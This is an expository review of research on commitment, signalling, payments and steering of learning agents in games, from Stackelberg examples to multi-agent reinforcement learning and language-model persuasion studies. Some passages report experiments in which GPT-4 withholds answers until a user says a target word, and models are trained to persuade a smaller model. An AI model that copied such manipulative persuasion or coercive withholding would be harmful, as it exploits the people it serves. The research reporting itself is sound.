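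No signal could get the leader to play bottom, because bottom is strictly dominated. Commitment can, because the follower responds to it. If the leader commits to bottom, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to top, the follower plays left and the leader gets 2. The commitment has to be binding, because once the follower has settled on right, the leader would rather switch to top and get 4. An outsider could also produce bottom and right by promising payments, but by Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula this would cost 1, the amount the leader would gain by switching.

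The leader can do better still by committing to odds. Let p be the probability of top. The follower expects p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, and so plays right if p is at most 2/3. The leader then gets

4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 11/3, or about 3.67. Above 2/3, the follower switches to left and the leader gets 1 + p, which is never more than 2. At exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and the calculation assumes that the follower plays right.

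Both players gain if the leader commits to bottom, but the leader's best commitment leaves the follower with only 2/3, instead of the 1 available without commitment.

A secret commitment is worse for the leader than no commitment. If the leader secretly commits to bottom, the follower still plays left. Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff in this case as 2, but their payoff table lists it as 1. Commitment also fails to change the follower's choice if the follower has a dominant action, as each suspect does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

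### A robot that always helps

Hammond and colleagues represent commitment as a pre-policy intervention on one agent's decision rule. In *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues turned this way of analysing games into a method for steering them.

The first example involves a household robot that can either cook or help its owner take out the trash. The owner can do the job or call in outside help. In each cell of the payoff table, the robot's payoff comes first.

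| | Owner does the job | Owner calls in help |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot joins in** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Robot cooks** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for the owner and the robot to take on the trash together, and another for the robot to cook while the owner calls in help. Taking on the trash is the best choice for either of them only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Liu and colleagues fix the robot's rule so that it always joins in. The owner knows this and works with the robot, for a payoff of 2, instead of calling in help, for a payoff of 1.

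For the owner, this is a pre-decision intervention. But the robot no longer chooses anything, because the designer controls it, which is possible only if someone can program the robot.

In larger games, the best rule to impose may be less obvious. Liu and colleagues search for it by trying a rule, letting the other agents learn their best responses, estimating how likely the desired outcome is, and adjusting the rule to make it more likely. They list the need for trained responses from the other agents as a limitation.

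They also tried the idea on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in simulated haggling over an object that cost the seller 40 units. Without an intervention, the buyer paid about 46 on average. The intervention had the buyer announce a fixed price and ignore counter-offers, while GPT-4 adjusted the price from one negotiation to the next. The buyer then consistently paid less than 46, and in one transcript the seller accepted 42. The leader's game would suggest this result, because a seller who believes the price is final gains from accepting anything above 40, so a buyer who can commit takes most of the surplus.

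In another test, one copy of GPT-4 tried to get a user to say "banana" and often withheld its answers until the user did. With an opening message, the word came up later in the conversation. GPT-4 graded how informative the answers were, from 1 to 10. Across four topics, the average grade was 4.1 without a message, 7.3 with a message GPT-4 had learned to write, and 7.7 with one a person had written. (Liu and colleagues report the last average as 7.42, but their four grades average 7.7.) Almost all of the gain came from science and fitness, where the grade without a message was 1. On pet care, it was already 7.6.

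The message works like a conditional promise. It changes what the helper expects to have to do to get the word, but not how much the helper wants it. The grades don't show whether the user ever kept the promise. GPT-4 graded the same fixed conversation ten times, so the margins of error measure only how much its grading varied, not how much the conversations themselves would vary.

Changing a game in advance can also remove a stable outcome. Liu and colleagues describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players get 3 if they make the same gesture, so each of the three matching pairs is an equilibrium. If a judge announces a return to the ordinary rules, no pair of fixed gestures is an equilibrium. Conversely, fixing some rules can guarantee an equilibrium in a game that lacks one because an agent can't remember its own earlier decisions. In their example, though, the designer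 fixes both of the forgetful agent's decisions, so only one agent has anything left to decide.

### An extra input for one agent

Five of the seven researchers later developed the pre-strategy intervention (PSI), in the 2025 paper that also contains the warehouse game. PSI applies to groups of programs that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Liu and colleagues argue that guiding every member of such a group may be impractical. For example, nobody can simultaneously instruct all the self-driving cars merging onto a highway, partly because the cars have no common way of communicating. But someone might be able to tell one car to yield, and the others could adjust to it.

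PSI adds a node called the pre-decision variable to the graph of the game, with an arrow into the targeted agent's decision. A rule called the pre-policy sets this node's value. The pre-policy takes in whatever the targeted agent observes, along with a guidance signal that represents an extra goal, and outputs the guidance, which in the experiments is a list of 16 to 256 numbers. Unlike the household robot, the targeted agent keeps its own decision rule, which takes the guidance as an additional input.

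Every agent gets a payoff for the team's task, and the targeted agent also gets a payoff for the extra goal. The total is

U_tot = U_task + U_sec,

where U_sec is the payoff for the extra goal. The designer's preferred equilibrium achieves this goal and ties with other equilibria for the highest task payoff. Liu and colleagues assume that the extra goal never conflicts with the task. The warehouse doesn't quite fit this description, since one of its equilibria is better for both companies than the other. A closer fit would be two drivers who have to agree on a side of the road.

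Let u* be the total payoff the designer wants, e an equilibrium and g the pre-strategy, meaning the guidance that the pre-policy produces. Written as sums, the causal effect of the intervention is

Δ = Σ P(u* | e) × P(e | g) − Σ P(u* | e) × P(e),

where both sums run over the equilibria that the agents might reach. The first sum is the probability of getting u* with the guidance, and the second is the probability without it. Suppose the robot and its owner are equally likely to settle on either of their two equilibria, and the designer wants them to work together. The second sum is then 1/2. Guidance that always led to teamwork would raise the probability to 1, for a causal effect of 1/2. If they would have worked together anyway, the same guidance would have no effect.

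The second sum doesn't depend on the guidance, so a designer looking for the best guidance can ignore it. The first sum depends on how likely the agents are to reach each equilibrium once one of them has the guidance, and payoffs alone don't determine those probabilities.

In practice, Liu and colleagues train the pre-policy and the agents together to maximise the sum of the task reward and the reward for the extra goal, without estimating these probabilities. This can favour guidance with a smaller causal effect. If u* is 10, for example, guidance that always leads to a total of 9 has a smaller causal effect than guidance that leads to 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, but its average reward is 9 rather than 5.

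### Why independent learners might benefit

When several programs learn at the same time, each has to adapt to partners that are also changing, a problem called non-stationarity. In a relevance graph it appears as a loop, because each agent's best rule depends on the others' rules. One remedy is centralised training, in which the programs learn together from shared information but act separately afterwards. Koller and Milch's theory suggests this remedy, because it solves a loop by treating all its decisions as one joint problem.

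The alternative is to remove the loop. If the relevance graph is acyclic, we can solve the game one decision at a time, starting with one whose best rule doesn't depend on any other. Liu and colleagues expect guidance for one agent to provide this starting point. They expect the targeted agent to learn from the guidance and its teammates to learn to respond. They therefore predict that PSI will help independent learners, which each treat the rest of the team as part of the environment.

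However, an extra input doesn't remove a loop by itself. Company A's payoff depends on what B does, so A needs to know B's rule with or without guidance. In Liu and colleagues' diagram of unguided learning, one agent's behaviour acts as a signal that affects the other's payoff. In their diagram of PSI, the signal comes from outside the group, which seems to be why the loop disappears.

But in a team task, the targeted agent's reward also depends directly on what its teammates do. A hint in a card game helps little if the partner ignores it. The designer could fully remove the loop by fixing the targeted agent's rule, as with the household robot, or by rewarding the agent enough to make one rule best whatever its teammates do. With PSI, the graph gives a reason to expect some improvement, but it doesn't show that independent learners will find an equilibrium.

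### What the proposition proves

Liu and colleagues also give PSI a theoretical guarantee, almost identical to one in the 2024 paper. Their proposition is that at least one pre-strategy intervention doesn't lower the probability of the desired total payoff, and that at least one maximises the causal effect.

The first part holds because the designer has the option of doing nothing, which leaves the probability unchanged. The second part follows from the extreme value theorem under two assumptions. The set of possible pre-strategies has to be compact, which for lists of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. The probability of the desired payoff also has to be upper semicontinuous, which means that its value at any pre-strategy is at least as high as the values it approaches nearby.

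The leader's choice of odds shows what can go wrong without the second assumption. The leader gets 3 + p when p is below 2/3, and 1 + p when it is above. At p = 2/3 the follower is indifferent. If it plays right, the leader gets 11/3, which is the maximum. If it plays left, the leader gets only 5/3, and no value of p is optimal, because the leader can always get closer to 11/3 by moving p closer to 2/3 from below. In this game, upper semicontinuity means that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

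Liu and colleagues use ordinary rock-paper-scissors to justify assuming something weaker than full continuity. In equilibrium, both players choose each gesture a third of the time. If one player becomes slightly less likely to play rock, the probability that the other plays paper drops from 1/3 to 0, so full continuity is too strong an assumption. But the example violates the weaker assumption too. If the first player instead becomes slightly more likely to play rock, and splits the rest evenly between the other gestures, the probability that the other plays paper jumps from 1/3 to 1.

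Even when both assumptions hold, the best intervention may achieve nothing. Suppose the designer wants both suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma to stay silent, but can add an input to only one suspect's decision. Both suspects defect whatever the input is, so the probability of mutual silence is 0 under every pre-strategy, and the maximum exists but is also 0. The proposition therefore doesn't establish that agents will reach the preferred equilibrium, or even that PSI can make it more likely. The proof also doesn't use the relevance graph, so it gives no reason to think that guiding one agent is enough.

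### Landmarks and card games

The case for PSI therefore depends mainly on experiments, which Liu and colleagues ran in two simulated environments. In the first, the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, three programs move around a plane and try to cover three landmarks without colliding. The extra goal sends one program to a particular landmark, and its extra reward is the negative of its distance from that landmark. The team can divide the landmarks in six ways. The guidance rules out four of these, and the other two programs still have to settle which of them goes to each remaining landmark. In another version, the guided program's target is the landmark farthest from its teammates.

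The second environment is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. The team has to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. Giving a hint uses up a shared token and discarding a card recovers one, so good teams rely on conventions that make each move more informative. Liu and colleagues used two conventions as extra goals:

- "5 Save" protects the 5s, since the deck has only one of each colour. If a partner holds a 5 that nobody has hinted at, the guided player loses 1 for giving a hint that doesn't point to such a card.
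- "The Chop" makes discards predictable by specifying which card to discard. The guided player loses 2 for discarding a different card, and 1 for discarding when every card in its hand has already received a hint.

They compared four main conditions.

| Condition | Who gets the guidance | Who gets the extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base algorithm | Nobody | Nobody |
| Intrinsic reward | Nobody | The targeted agent |
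| PSI | The targeted agent | The targeted agent |
| Global PSI | Every agent | Every agent |

The base algorithms included both independent learners and centrally trained ones. Most of the landmark runs lasted 2 million steps, and the Hanabi runs lasted 1 billion. Liu and colleagues plot average returns with 95% confidence intervals over five random seeds, which is a small number for training that can vary a lot.

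The results fit the prediction about independent learners. In the landmark task, IQL, an independent algorithm, did about as well with PSI as VDN, a centrally trained one, and notably better than it did without PSI. In Hanabi, independent learners with PSI matched or beat the centrally trained algorithms. But this doesn't show that PSI removed the loop, because a more predictable teammate would help independent learners even if the loop remained.

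PSI's advantage over a base algorithm depends on whether the programs in the base algorithm's team share one set of learned parameters or each have their own. PSI gave each program its own set so that the guidance would directly train only one of them. It generally beat base algorithms with separate parameters by a large margin, although the gap was smaller for one algorithm playing Hanabi with The Chop. But base algorithms with shared parameters did about as well as PSI in the farthest-landmark task, and often in Hanabi with The Chop. Someone who controls the whole team may therefore be able to get similar results by having its programs share parameters. PSI is more useful to a designer who can change only one program.

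PSI also outperformed LIIR and LAIES, which give every agent extra rewards but don't target a particular convention. However, Liu and colleagues left out one of LAIES's two kinds of reward because it requires information about the agents' joint actions, which the other methods don't use. The comparison therefore doesn't test the complete LAIES method.

### One agent or all of them?

Guiding every agent can work less well than guiding one. In two-player Hanabi, targeted PSI and global PSI got similar game scores, but guided players followed the convention less closely on average when both had guidance. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning goals that don't interfere with one another when several agents are guided. In four-player Hanabi, targeted PSI scored significantly higher than both the base algorithm and global PSI.

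The convention score covers only the players that receive guidance. Under targeted PSI, it measures how well one player follows the convention, but not whether its partner has adopted it. The evidence that the intervention affects the rest of the group comes from the team's task score. A higher score suggests that teammates have adapted to the guided player, but they could do this without following the convention themselves.

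A player could also earn a high convention score in an unintended way, by never giving hints and so never incurring the 5 Save penalty. This is unlikely to explain the results, since a team can hardly do well at Hanabi without hints, but a high convention score alone proves little. Liu and colleagues treat high, stable scores as strong evidence that the players have reached the preferred equilibrium. A direct test would hold one player's rule fixed and check whether the other could gain by changing its own.

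Guidance was less reliable when conditions changed between training and testing. Liu and colleagues added noise to the players' beliefs about their cards in Hanabi with The Chop. When noise at a scale of 0.2 was present in both training and testing, PSI still generally outperformed the base algorithm, and the guided player kept to the convention. When noise at a scale of 0.05 was present only in training, PSI kept its advantage in game score, but the guided player followed the convention about as well as an unguided one with its own parameters. When noise was present only in testing, even at a scale of 0.02, PSI had no significant advantage in following the convention, and its game score was about the same as that of the base algorithm with shared parameters.

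### Guidance or reward?

PSI is partly a payoff intervention, because it gives the targeted agent an extra, intrinsic reward as well as an extra input. Liu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the input by comparing PSI with the intrinsic reward alone. The targeted agent achieved the extra goal in both conditions, but the team did notably better on the main task with PSI. The reward was therefore enough to steer the agent towards the extra goal, and the input helped it pursue that goal without neglecting the main task.

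None of the conditions provides guidance without the reward, so the experiments can't show whether guidance alone would steer any agent. To test this, Liu and colleagues could reward the pre-policy for the extra goal while rewarding the agent only for the task.

In theory, guidance alone could work in some games. If several conventions are equally good for the team, an agent loses nothing by following guidance towards one of them, as long as its partner expects it to. The guidance would then select an equilibrium, as the traffic light did for the two drivers. A small reward could also be enough to settle the choice. Liu and colleagues set the ratio for the extra reward to 0.02 or 0.035 in Hanabi, compared with 0.2 or 0.6 in the landmark task. If following the convention meant giving up some of the task reward, the agent would need compensation.

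The extra reward could also do harm, because it can change which policy is best for the agent. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based rewards avoid this problem, but this reward isn't potential-based. In the landmark task, for example, it may send the guided program across the plane to a landmark that a teammate could reach sooner. Liu and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that the extra goal doesn't conflict with the task.

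The guidance also contains little that the agent couldn't already observe, and nothing directly about its teammates' plans, because the pre-policy computes it from the agent's own observations and the extra reward from the previous step. Its benefit might come from a better summary of what the agent sees, or just from a larger network. Comparing PSI with a module of the same size that receives irrelevant numbers would help to separate these explanations.

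In some of the algorithms, the guidance goes only to the critic, a network that estimates future rewards during training. The critic doesn't pick actions, so the guidance can affect the agent's play only through what the agent has learned. This differs from the graph, where the pre-decision variable has an arrow directly into the decision.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they implement PSI with an intrinsic reward, but they say their contribution is the framework behind it. In that framework, the designer analyzes how the agents causally depend on one another and uses the analysis to create a signal for one agent that serves a goal for the whole system. They say other methods typically reward agents for things like novelty, and often reward all of them.

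This distinguishes PSI's purpose from that of most intrinsic rewards. But Liu and colleagues made little use of the causal analysis when designing the interventions in these experiments. They chose the targeted agent by hand and based the Hanabi rewards on conventions that people already use. They used the graph mainly to predict that independent learners would benefit. To show that causal analysis leads to better interventions, they would have to compare targets or rewards chosen with the graph against ones chosen without it.

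### Which agent to target

One experiment suggests that the choice of target matters. Liu and colleagues made one of the three programs in the landmark task five times as fast as the others. The group did slightly better when the researchers guided one of the slower programs than when they guided the fast one, which a designer might expect to be the most influential target. They suggest that the main difficulty was coordination between the two slower programs, and that making one of them more predictable eased it. They offered this explanation after seeing the result.

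The paper gives no general rule for choosing which agent to target. One candidate it mentions is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens around it. But in the experiment with different speeds, the fast program was the worse target, even though it presumably had more empowerment.

As in Hammond and colleagues' framework, the designer has to know the structure of the game, and Liu and colleagues accept that this is difficult in realistic settings. They leave guiding several chosen agents at once to future work. It might be useful in tasks like the landmark task, where sending one program to its landmark leaves two ways to divide the rest, but sending two programs to different landmarks leaves only one.

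## Do these results hold for agents that learn by trial and error?

The judge in the courtroom example knows how often the investigation returns "guilty" for innocent defendants, so she can work out how strongly a "guilty" result points to guilt. A program that learns by trial and error isn't given the sender's rule, so the signals have no meaning for it at first. It learns how to respond to each signal by acting, receiving a reward, and becoming more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards after that signal.

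### What a learner can find out from a letter

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to train a sender and a receiver together. Its first test is a standard example in which a professor writes recommendation letters. A third of her students are strong and the rest are weak. A company gains 1 by hiring a strong student, loses 1 by hiring a weak one and gets 0 if it doesn't hire. The professor gets 1 for each student the company hires.

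| The professor's letters | Her average payoff | The company's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recommend every strong student and just under half of the weak ones | Just under 2/3 | Just above 0 |

If the company knows her rule, the last row is the professor's best option. But suppose the company has to learn what her letters mean, and she recommends every strong student and 40% of the weak ones. Of every nine students she recommends, five are strong and four are weak, so the company gains an average of 1/9 per hire. Its first five hires have about a 40% chance of losing money overall. Even after 80 hires, its expected average gain is only about one standard error above zero. If it stops hiring, it gets 0 every time and learns nothing more about the letters. The professor then has no reason to write informative ones, and neither side can escape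 this "babbling" equilibrium alone.

Signals and rewards also enter the learning process at different points. A learning program alternates between acting, which produces experience, and updating, when it adjusts its decision rule to fit that experience. A signal is an input to the decision rule, so if the professor changes her letters, the company immediately hires different students and collects different experience. A reward is used only in the update, so if she started paying the company for each hire, it would choose as before until its next update.

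Lin and colleagues treat this as the main technical difference between the two kinds of influence. The difference applies to rewards that the agent discovers by receiving them. If the professor announced the payment and the program took the announcement as an input, the announcement would be a signal. Zhang and Zhu point out that an adversary could manipulate a group of agents with disinformation, without tampering with any agent's system, because signals arrive through an agent's ordinary inputs.

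### Training the professor

Let φ(σ | s) be the probability that the sender sends signal σ in state s, and π(a | σ) the probability that the receiver responds with action a. Let W(s, a) be the sender's expected total payoff once the receiver has taken action a in state s. Lin and colleagues train the sender with what they call the signalling gradient, which is proportional to the average of

W(s, a) × [∇ log φ(σ | s) + ∇ log π(a | σ)],

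where ∇ means the rate of change as the sender adjusts its own parameters. The first term in the brackets makes the sender use successful signals more often. The second shifts the signal in whatever direction makes the receiver more likely to take a useful action.

They argue that the usual method, which treats signals as the sender's actions and has no second term, gives a biased estimate. That isn't true if the receiver's rule stays fixed during the update. Suppose the professor sends "1" with probability x, and the company hires with probability h₁ after a "1" and h₀ after a "0". Her expected payoff is xh₁ + (1 − x)h₀, which changes at the rate h₁ − h₀ as x rises. The usual method gives

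x × h₁ × (1/x) − (1 − x) × h₀ × 1/(1 − x) = h₁ − h₀,

which is exactly right. The second term may still speed up learning, because it shows how the receiver would respond to a slightly different signal. A further effect, the influence of today's signals on how the receiver learns, would change the gradient, but Lin and colleagues leave it to future work.

Their other contribution is a new obedience constraint. The usual constraint treats each signal as a recommended action. They consider this too unforgiving for learners, because the receiver can only follow a recommendation or ignore it, and early recommendations are often bad. In their extended version, signals don't have to correspond to actions. For every pair of signals σ and σ′,

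Σ d(s) × φ(σ | s) × [π(a | σ) − π(a | σ′)] × W_R(s, a) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over states and actions, d(s) is how often state s occurs, and W_R is the receiver's expected total payoff. When the receiver gets σ, it must do at least as well by responding to σ in its usual way as by responding as if it had received σ′. Lin and colleagues prove that the sender's best outcome is the same under both versions.

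If the professor sends "1" for every strong student and a share f of weak ones, the constraint for that signal is

(1/3 − 2f/3) × (h₁ − h₀) ≥ 0.

If the company is more likely to hire after a "1", then f can be at most 1/2, as in the standard theory. If the company ignores the letters, h₁ equals h₀ and any f is allowed. The constraint therefore can't restore communication once the letters are uninformative and the company ignores them, but it can prevent the professor from recommending so many weak students that the company stops reading her letters.

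### What the trained senders did

Lin and colleagues ran each method with at least 15 random seeds. Without the constraint, both the usual gradient and the signalling gradient ended in babbling. An older method called DIAL, designed for agents with a shared goal, produced honest letters. With the constraint, both gradients reached the professor's best outcome, so the improvement here came from the constraint. The test used only two signals, matching the number of actions, so it doesn't show whether more signals would help.

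In some runs the professor learned to send "1" for strong students, and in others "0". The company learned the right meaning either way. But a company trained in one run would misread a professor trained in another until it had learned her code. This casts some doubt on the suggestion by Lin and colleagues that a trained sender should be able to persuade any rational agent it meets later.

In the second test, the receiver moves around a small grid containing a red apple and a green one. It wants green apples but can see only its own position. The sender sees everything and wants the receiver to collect red ones. Each also loses reward at every step, and loses more the farther the receiver is from the apple that agent wants. The sender therefore has to reveal enough about the green apple for the receiver to keep following its signals, while steering it towards the red one. Lin and colleagues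 report that the signalling gradient was essential in this task, where each move affects later ones. On the smaller grid, the sender's payoff fell when the receiver could see more for itself.

They also required the professor to leave the receiver a larger gain from listening to her. They measured honesty as the gap between how often she sends "1" for strong students and how often she sends it for weak ones. This gap is 1 for honest letters and about 1/2 under the strategy that is best for her in theory. It grew with the required gain and with the penalty for falling short of it, until she was almost fully honest.

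All these experiments have one sender and one receiver. Lin and colleagues define a version with several receivers but haven't tested it.

### Agents that look ahead

The obedience constraint in the standard theory compares payoffs from a single decision. An agent that meets the same sender repeatedly may gain by disobeying good advice, because disobeying can lead the sender to give better advice later.

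Suppose the professor recommends 40% of weak students. The company then earns an average of 1/15 per student if it follows her recommendations, compared with 1/3 if her letters were honest. If it refuses to hire in one round and she responds by being honest from then on, it gives up 1/15 now and gains an extra 4/15 in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, refusing is worth γ/(3(1 − γ)) and obeying is worth 1/(15(1 − γ)), so the company should refuse if γ is above 0.2. The closer she gets to her one-round optimum, the less the company gives up by refusing.

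Of course, the professor may not give in. She could threaten to stop writing informative letters if the company ever rejects a student she recommends, or promise more honest letters later if it hires now. Her best rule then depends on the whole history of their dealings, and such rules are hard to compute. Lin and colleagues credit Gan and colleagues (2022) with a proof that persuading a far-sighted agent in a sequential problem is NP-hard. They also describe two ways of making the problem easier to learn:

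- Wu and colleagues (2022) have the sender meet a new, short-sighted agent at every step. None of these agents expects to meet the sender again, so none has a reason to hold out for better advice.
- Bernasconi and colleagues (2022) keep the far-sighted agent, and give a learning method for a sender who doesn't know the prior.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, describe the signalling rules of Gan and colleagues as based on threats and those in a later paper by Bernasconi and colleagues as based on promises, and regard both as bargaining tactics. In their view, a sender in the standard theory has two advantages that are easy to confuse: she knows the state, and she commits first. The professor can insist on her favourite rule because the company can only accept or reject it. If the company could commit first to hiring nobody unless the letters were honest, the professor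 would do best to be honest and would get 1/3, even though she still knew more. In a long relationship, the sender does not automatically commit first, so she needs a way to do so before the receiver does.

### Steering agents that have no regret

Trial and error also changes what payments can achieve. In the warehouse example, the landlord's promise cost nothing because both companies understood it and immediately dropped the action it made worse. A learner finds out about the promise by acting, so the landlord may have to pay while it learns. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) worked out what an outsider can achieve in repeated play if she assumes only that the agents have no regret in the long run, in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*.

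An agent's regret after T rounds is the most it could have earned by playing one fixed strategy throughout, minus what it actually earned:

Reg(T) = maxₓ Σ vₜ(x) − Σ vₜ(xₜ),

where xₜ is its strategy in round t, and vₜ is its payoff given that round's payments and the other agents' play. An agent is a no-regret learner if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round shrinks to zero. Standard algorithms achieve regret proportional to √T. This is a much weaker assumption than the rationality of earlier sections, and it doesn't lead agents to good outcomes by itself. If both companies prioritise speed for ever, neither has any regret, because optimising space alone would have earned it 3 per round instead of 5.

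Suppose the landlord promises 5 to any company that optimises while its neighbour prioritises speed. Optimising is then better by 3 whatever the neighbour does (9 against 6, or 8 against 5), so each round spent on speed adds 3 to a company's regret. Suppose also that a company's regret after T rounds is at most 3√T. After 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most 300, so it has prioritised speed at most 100 times. The landlord therefore owes the company's neighbour at most 500 in total, or 0.05 per round. After a million rounds, the landlord owes the neighbour at most 5,000 in total, or 0.005 per round.

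The earlier promise of 2.1 was enough for companies that reason perfectly, but it is less suitable for learners. Under that promise, a company that prioritises speed when its neighbour does too loses only 0.1 per round, so the same regret of 300 would allow 3,000 such rounds.

### What a budget can buy

In this example, the limit on total payments grows without bound, while the average shrinks to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth in every game, because in some games steering fails under any fixed total budget B. In their proof, the agents play the bad equilibrium whenever the payments on offer leave it an equilibrium. To stop it being one, the outsider has to offer more than 1/2 for some other outcome, on a scale where the game's own payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The agents then play an outcome that earns them more than 1/2 in payments, which can happen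 fewer than 2B times before the money runs out. Allowing for a short initial phase, the agents play the bad equilibrium in all but B² + 2B rounds. With a budget of 10, that is all but 120 rounds, however long they play. Their regret over T rounds never exceeds 2√T.

If only the average payment has to shrink to zero, the outsider can steer agents to any equilibrium in fixed actions of a one-move game. On the same scale of 0 to 1, she offers

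- 1 to an agent that plays its part when somebody else doesn't, and
- a small bonus α to an agent that plays its part, whatever the others do.

The first payment is the promise from *K-Implementation*. The second, a bonus, is needed because an agent may be indifferent between its part in the equilibrium and another action, and could then deviate forever without regret. With the bonus, an agent loses at least α each time it deviates, so it deviates in at most Reg(T)/α rounds. A larger bonus reduces the number of deviations but costs more in every round. The two effects balance when α is roughly the square root of Reg(T)/T. If regret grows like √T, both the average payment and the distance from the target then shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

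Games with several moves are harder if the outsider sees only the moves that agents make, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. Zhang and colleagues show this with n hunters who can each go for a stag or a hare. Sometimes one hunter is picked at random to choose alone, and gets 1/2 for a hare and nothing for a stag. Otherwise, the hunters choose in turn, starting with one picked at random. They each get 1 if everyone goes for the stag, but as soon as anyone goes for a hare, the hunt ends and they all get nothing.

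If everyone is going for hares, the outsider can encourage a hunter to switch in two ways. She can pay a hunter for going for the stag alone, but she would still owe this payment regularly after everyone had switched, so her average payment would never approach zero. Or she can pay a hunter who starts a stag hunt that the next hunter abandons. With everyone else going for hares, this happens so rarely that the payment would have to be about n/2. So no fixed limit on individual payments is enough for every game. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, steering is possible, but halving the bound on average payments takes 256 times as many rounds.

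### What advice adds

Payments alone can't steer learners to some equilibria unless the payments continue. Consider two players who each choose between two actions, and get 1 each if they match and −1 each if they don't. Suppose an outsider wants them to play the equilibrium with the lowest total payoff, in which both choose at random. Neither player has a reason to keep randomising, because both actions are equally good against a random opponent. Zhang and colleagues prove that the outsider can't keep the players at this equilibrium unless the average payment stays above some fixed amount.

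The difficulty disappears if she can also advise each player privately. She tosses the coins herself and tells each player what to do. Following the advice is then a single fixed strategy, which she can reward like any other. Zhang and colleagues show that payments and advice together can steer no-regret learners to any Bayes correlated equilibrium, again with average payments that shrink to zero.

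The mediator in the game of Chicken, for example, no longer has to assume that the drivers will obey her private instructions, because they can learn to obey if she makes small payments. However, she has to know the game and a limit on the drivers' regret, and she has to keep paying.

If she sees the agents' full strategies, she doesn't have to know the best equilibrium in advance. She can search for it while she steers, although the guarantees improve more slowly. It is an open question whether she can also do this in games with several moves when she sees only the moves made.

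Zhang and colleagues tested their method for that harder setting on benchmark games such as a simplified form of poker. The learners used CFR+, a regret-minimising algorithm common in poker research. The theoretical payment sizes were too extreme to be practical, so the researchers fixed the larger payment and adjusted the bonus as play went on. In most games, a limit of 8 or less on the larger payment was enough to bring the learners to the exact target in a finite number of rounds. The guarantees don't automatically extend to learners like the company in the recommendation-letter task, which was trained with A2C, a neural-network method that has no general guarantee of low regret when other agents are learning too.

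### Language models as senders and receivers

A language model can reason about a signal it has never seen before, so it may not have to learn its meaning by trial and error. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin and colleagues tested how well five models from OpenAI and DeepSeek could solve persuasion and bargaining problems. They used 87 settings, 62 of which had known solutions, and ran each 12 times. The scenarios included grading students and selling products.

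Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, gave answers that correlated with the known solutions at 0.89 and 0.85, compared with 0.28 to 0.49 for the three chat models. The researchers then used the two reasoning models to study long-term persuasion, where the sender and receiver divide the gains from informative signals. The proposer's payoff could range from 1/3, an equal split, to 2/3, which left the other side with nothing. When the same side always proposed, o3 got 0.66 as proposer, and the two sides agreed in every run. This matches the standard theory, which predicts that the receiver will accept almost nothing.

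When the two sides took turns proposing, o3's average as final proposer was 0.49. Lin and colleagues conclude that taking turns makes the outcome fairer. They write that 10 of 12 runs ended in a roughly equal split and that the proposer took everything in the other two. But those outcomes would give an average of about 0.39, close to their figure of 0.40 for the matching bargaining task. If every persuasion run ended at one extreme or the other, an average of 0.49 means the proposer took everything in nearly half of them.

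The researchers told the models to be rational and self-interested in order to use them to calculate equilibria. The results therefore show that some models can work out what a rational receiver would do, but not that a model will behave like one without that instruction.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) studied persuasion through ordinary arguments. Senders such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o tried to move a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, towards a claim taken from online debates and other collections of arguments. The receiver chose one of seven stances, and the sender scored more the closer that stance was to the sender's side. Cheng and You report that stronger models persuaded more effectively. They also trained a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by rewarding it for successful persuasion, and found that it also got better at persuading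 receivers it hadn't trained against.

To check that the receiver could reasonably stand in for a rational agent, they asked 45 people to assess its responses in 149 three-round conversations, all with DeepSeek-R1 as the sender. On the whole, people judged that its beliefs moved in the right direction and by a sensible amount. This doesn't show that the receiver follows Bayes' rule. Testing that would require knowing how likely the sender was to make each argument if the claim were true and if it were false, and the receiver lacks this information too. In the training set-up, the sender sees the state before it writes, and nobody tells the receiver what rule the sender follows, so this is closer to cheap talk than to the prosecutor's public commitment.

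The standard theory suggests a simple check. Suppose the seven stances cover equal ranges of belief and the sender's score rises by one with each stance. The graph method from the courtroom example then shows that no sender can raise a Bayesian receiver's average stance by a full step, because the receiver's beliefs must average to its prior. A sender that raised the average by more than that across many claims would be exploiting a receiver that is too easily swayed, which is a different skill from choosing what to reveal to a rational receiver.

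## How well do signals work on people, compared with payments?

Unlike most learning programs, a person can read the sender's rule before acting on a signal. But people may not do the arithmetic, may doubt that others will do it, and may care about honesty or fairness as well as money. Experimenters test how much these factors matter by having volunteers play the games for real money.

### Recommendations in the game of Chicken

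*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) tested private recommendations on 192 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each played 40 rounds of Chicken against changing opponents and received recommendations in 20 of them. If both players yielded, they got 7 points each. If only one dared, that player got 9 and the other got 3. If both dared, they got nothing. Yielding therefore earned more on average if the other player yielded with probability below 3/5. Players were paid a dollar a point for two randomly chosen rounds.

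A computer made the recommendations, and the players knew the odds it used. Each group got one of four schemes. The "by chance" column shows how often choices would have matched the recommendations if players had ignored them and picked at random, as in the mixed equilibrium.

| What the computer recommended | Payoff if all obeyed | Followed | By chance | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dares and the other yields | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
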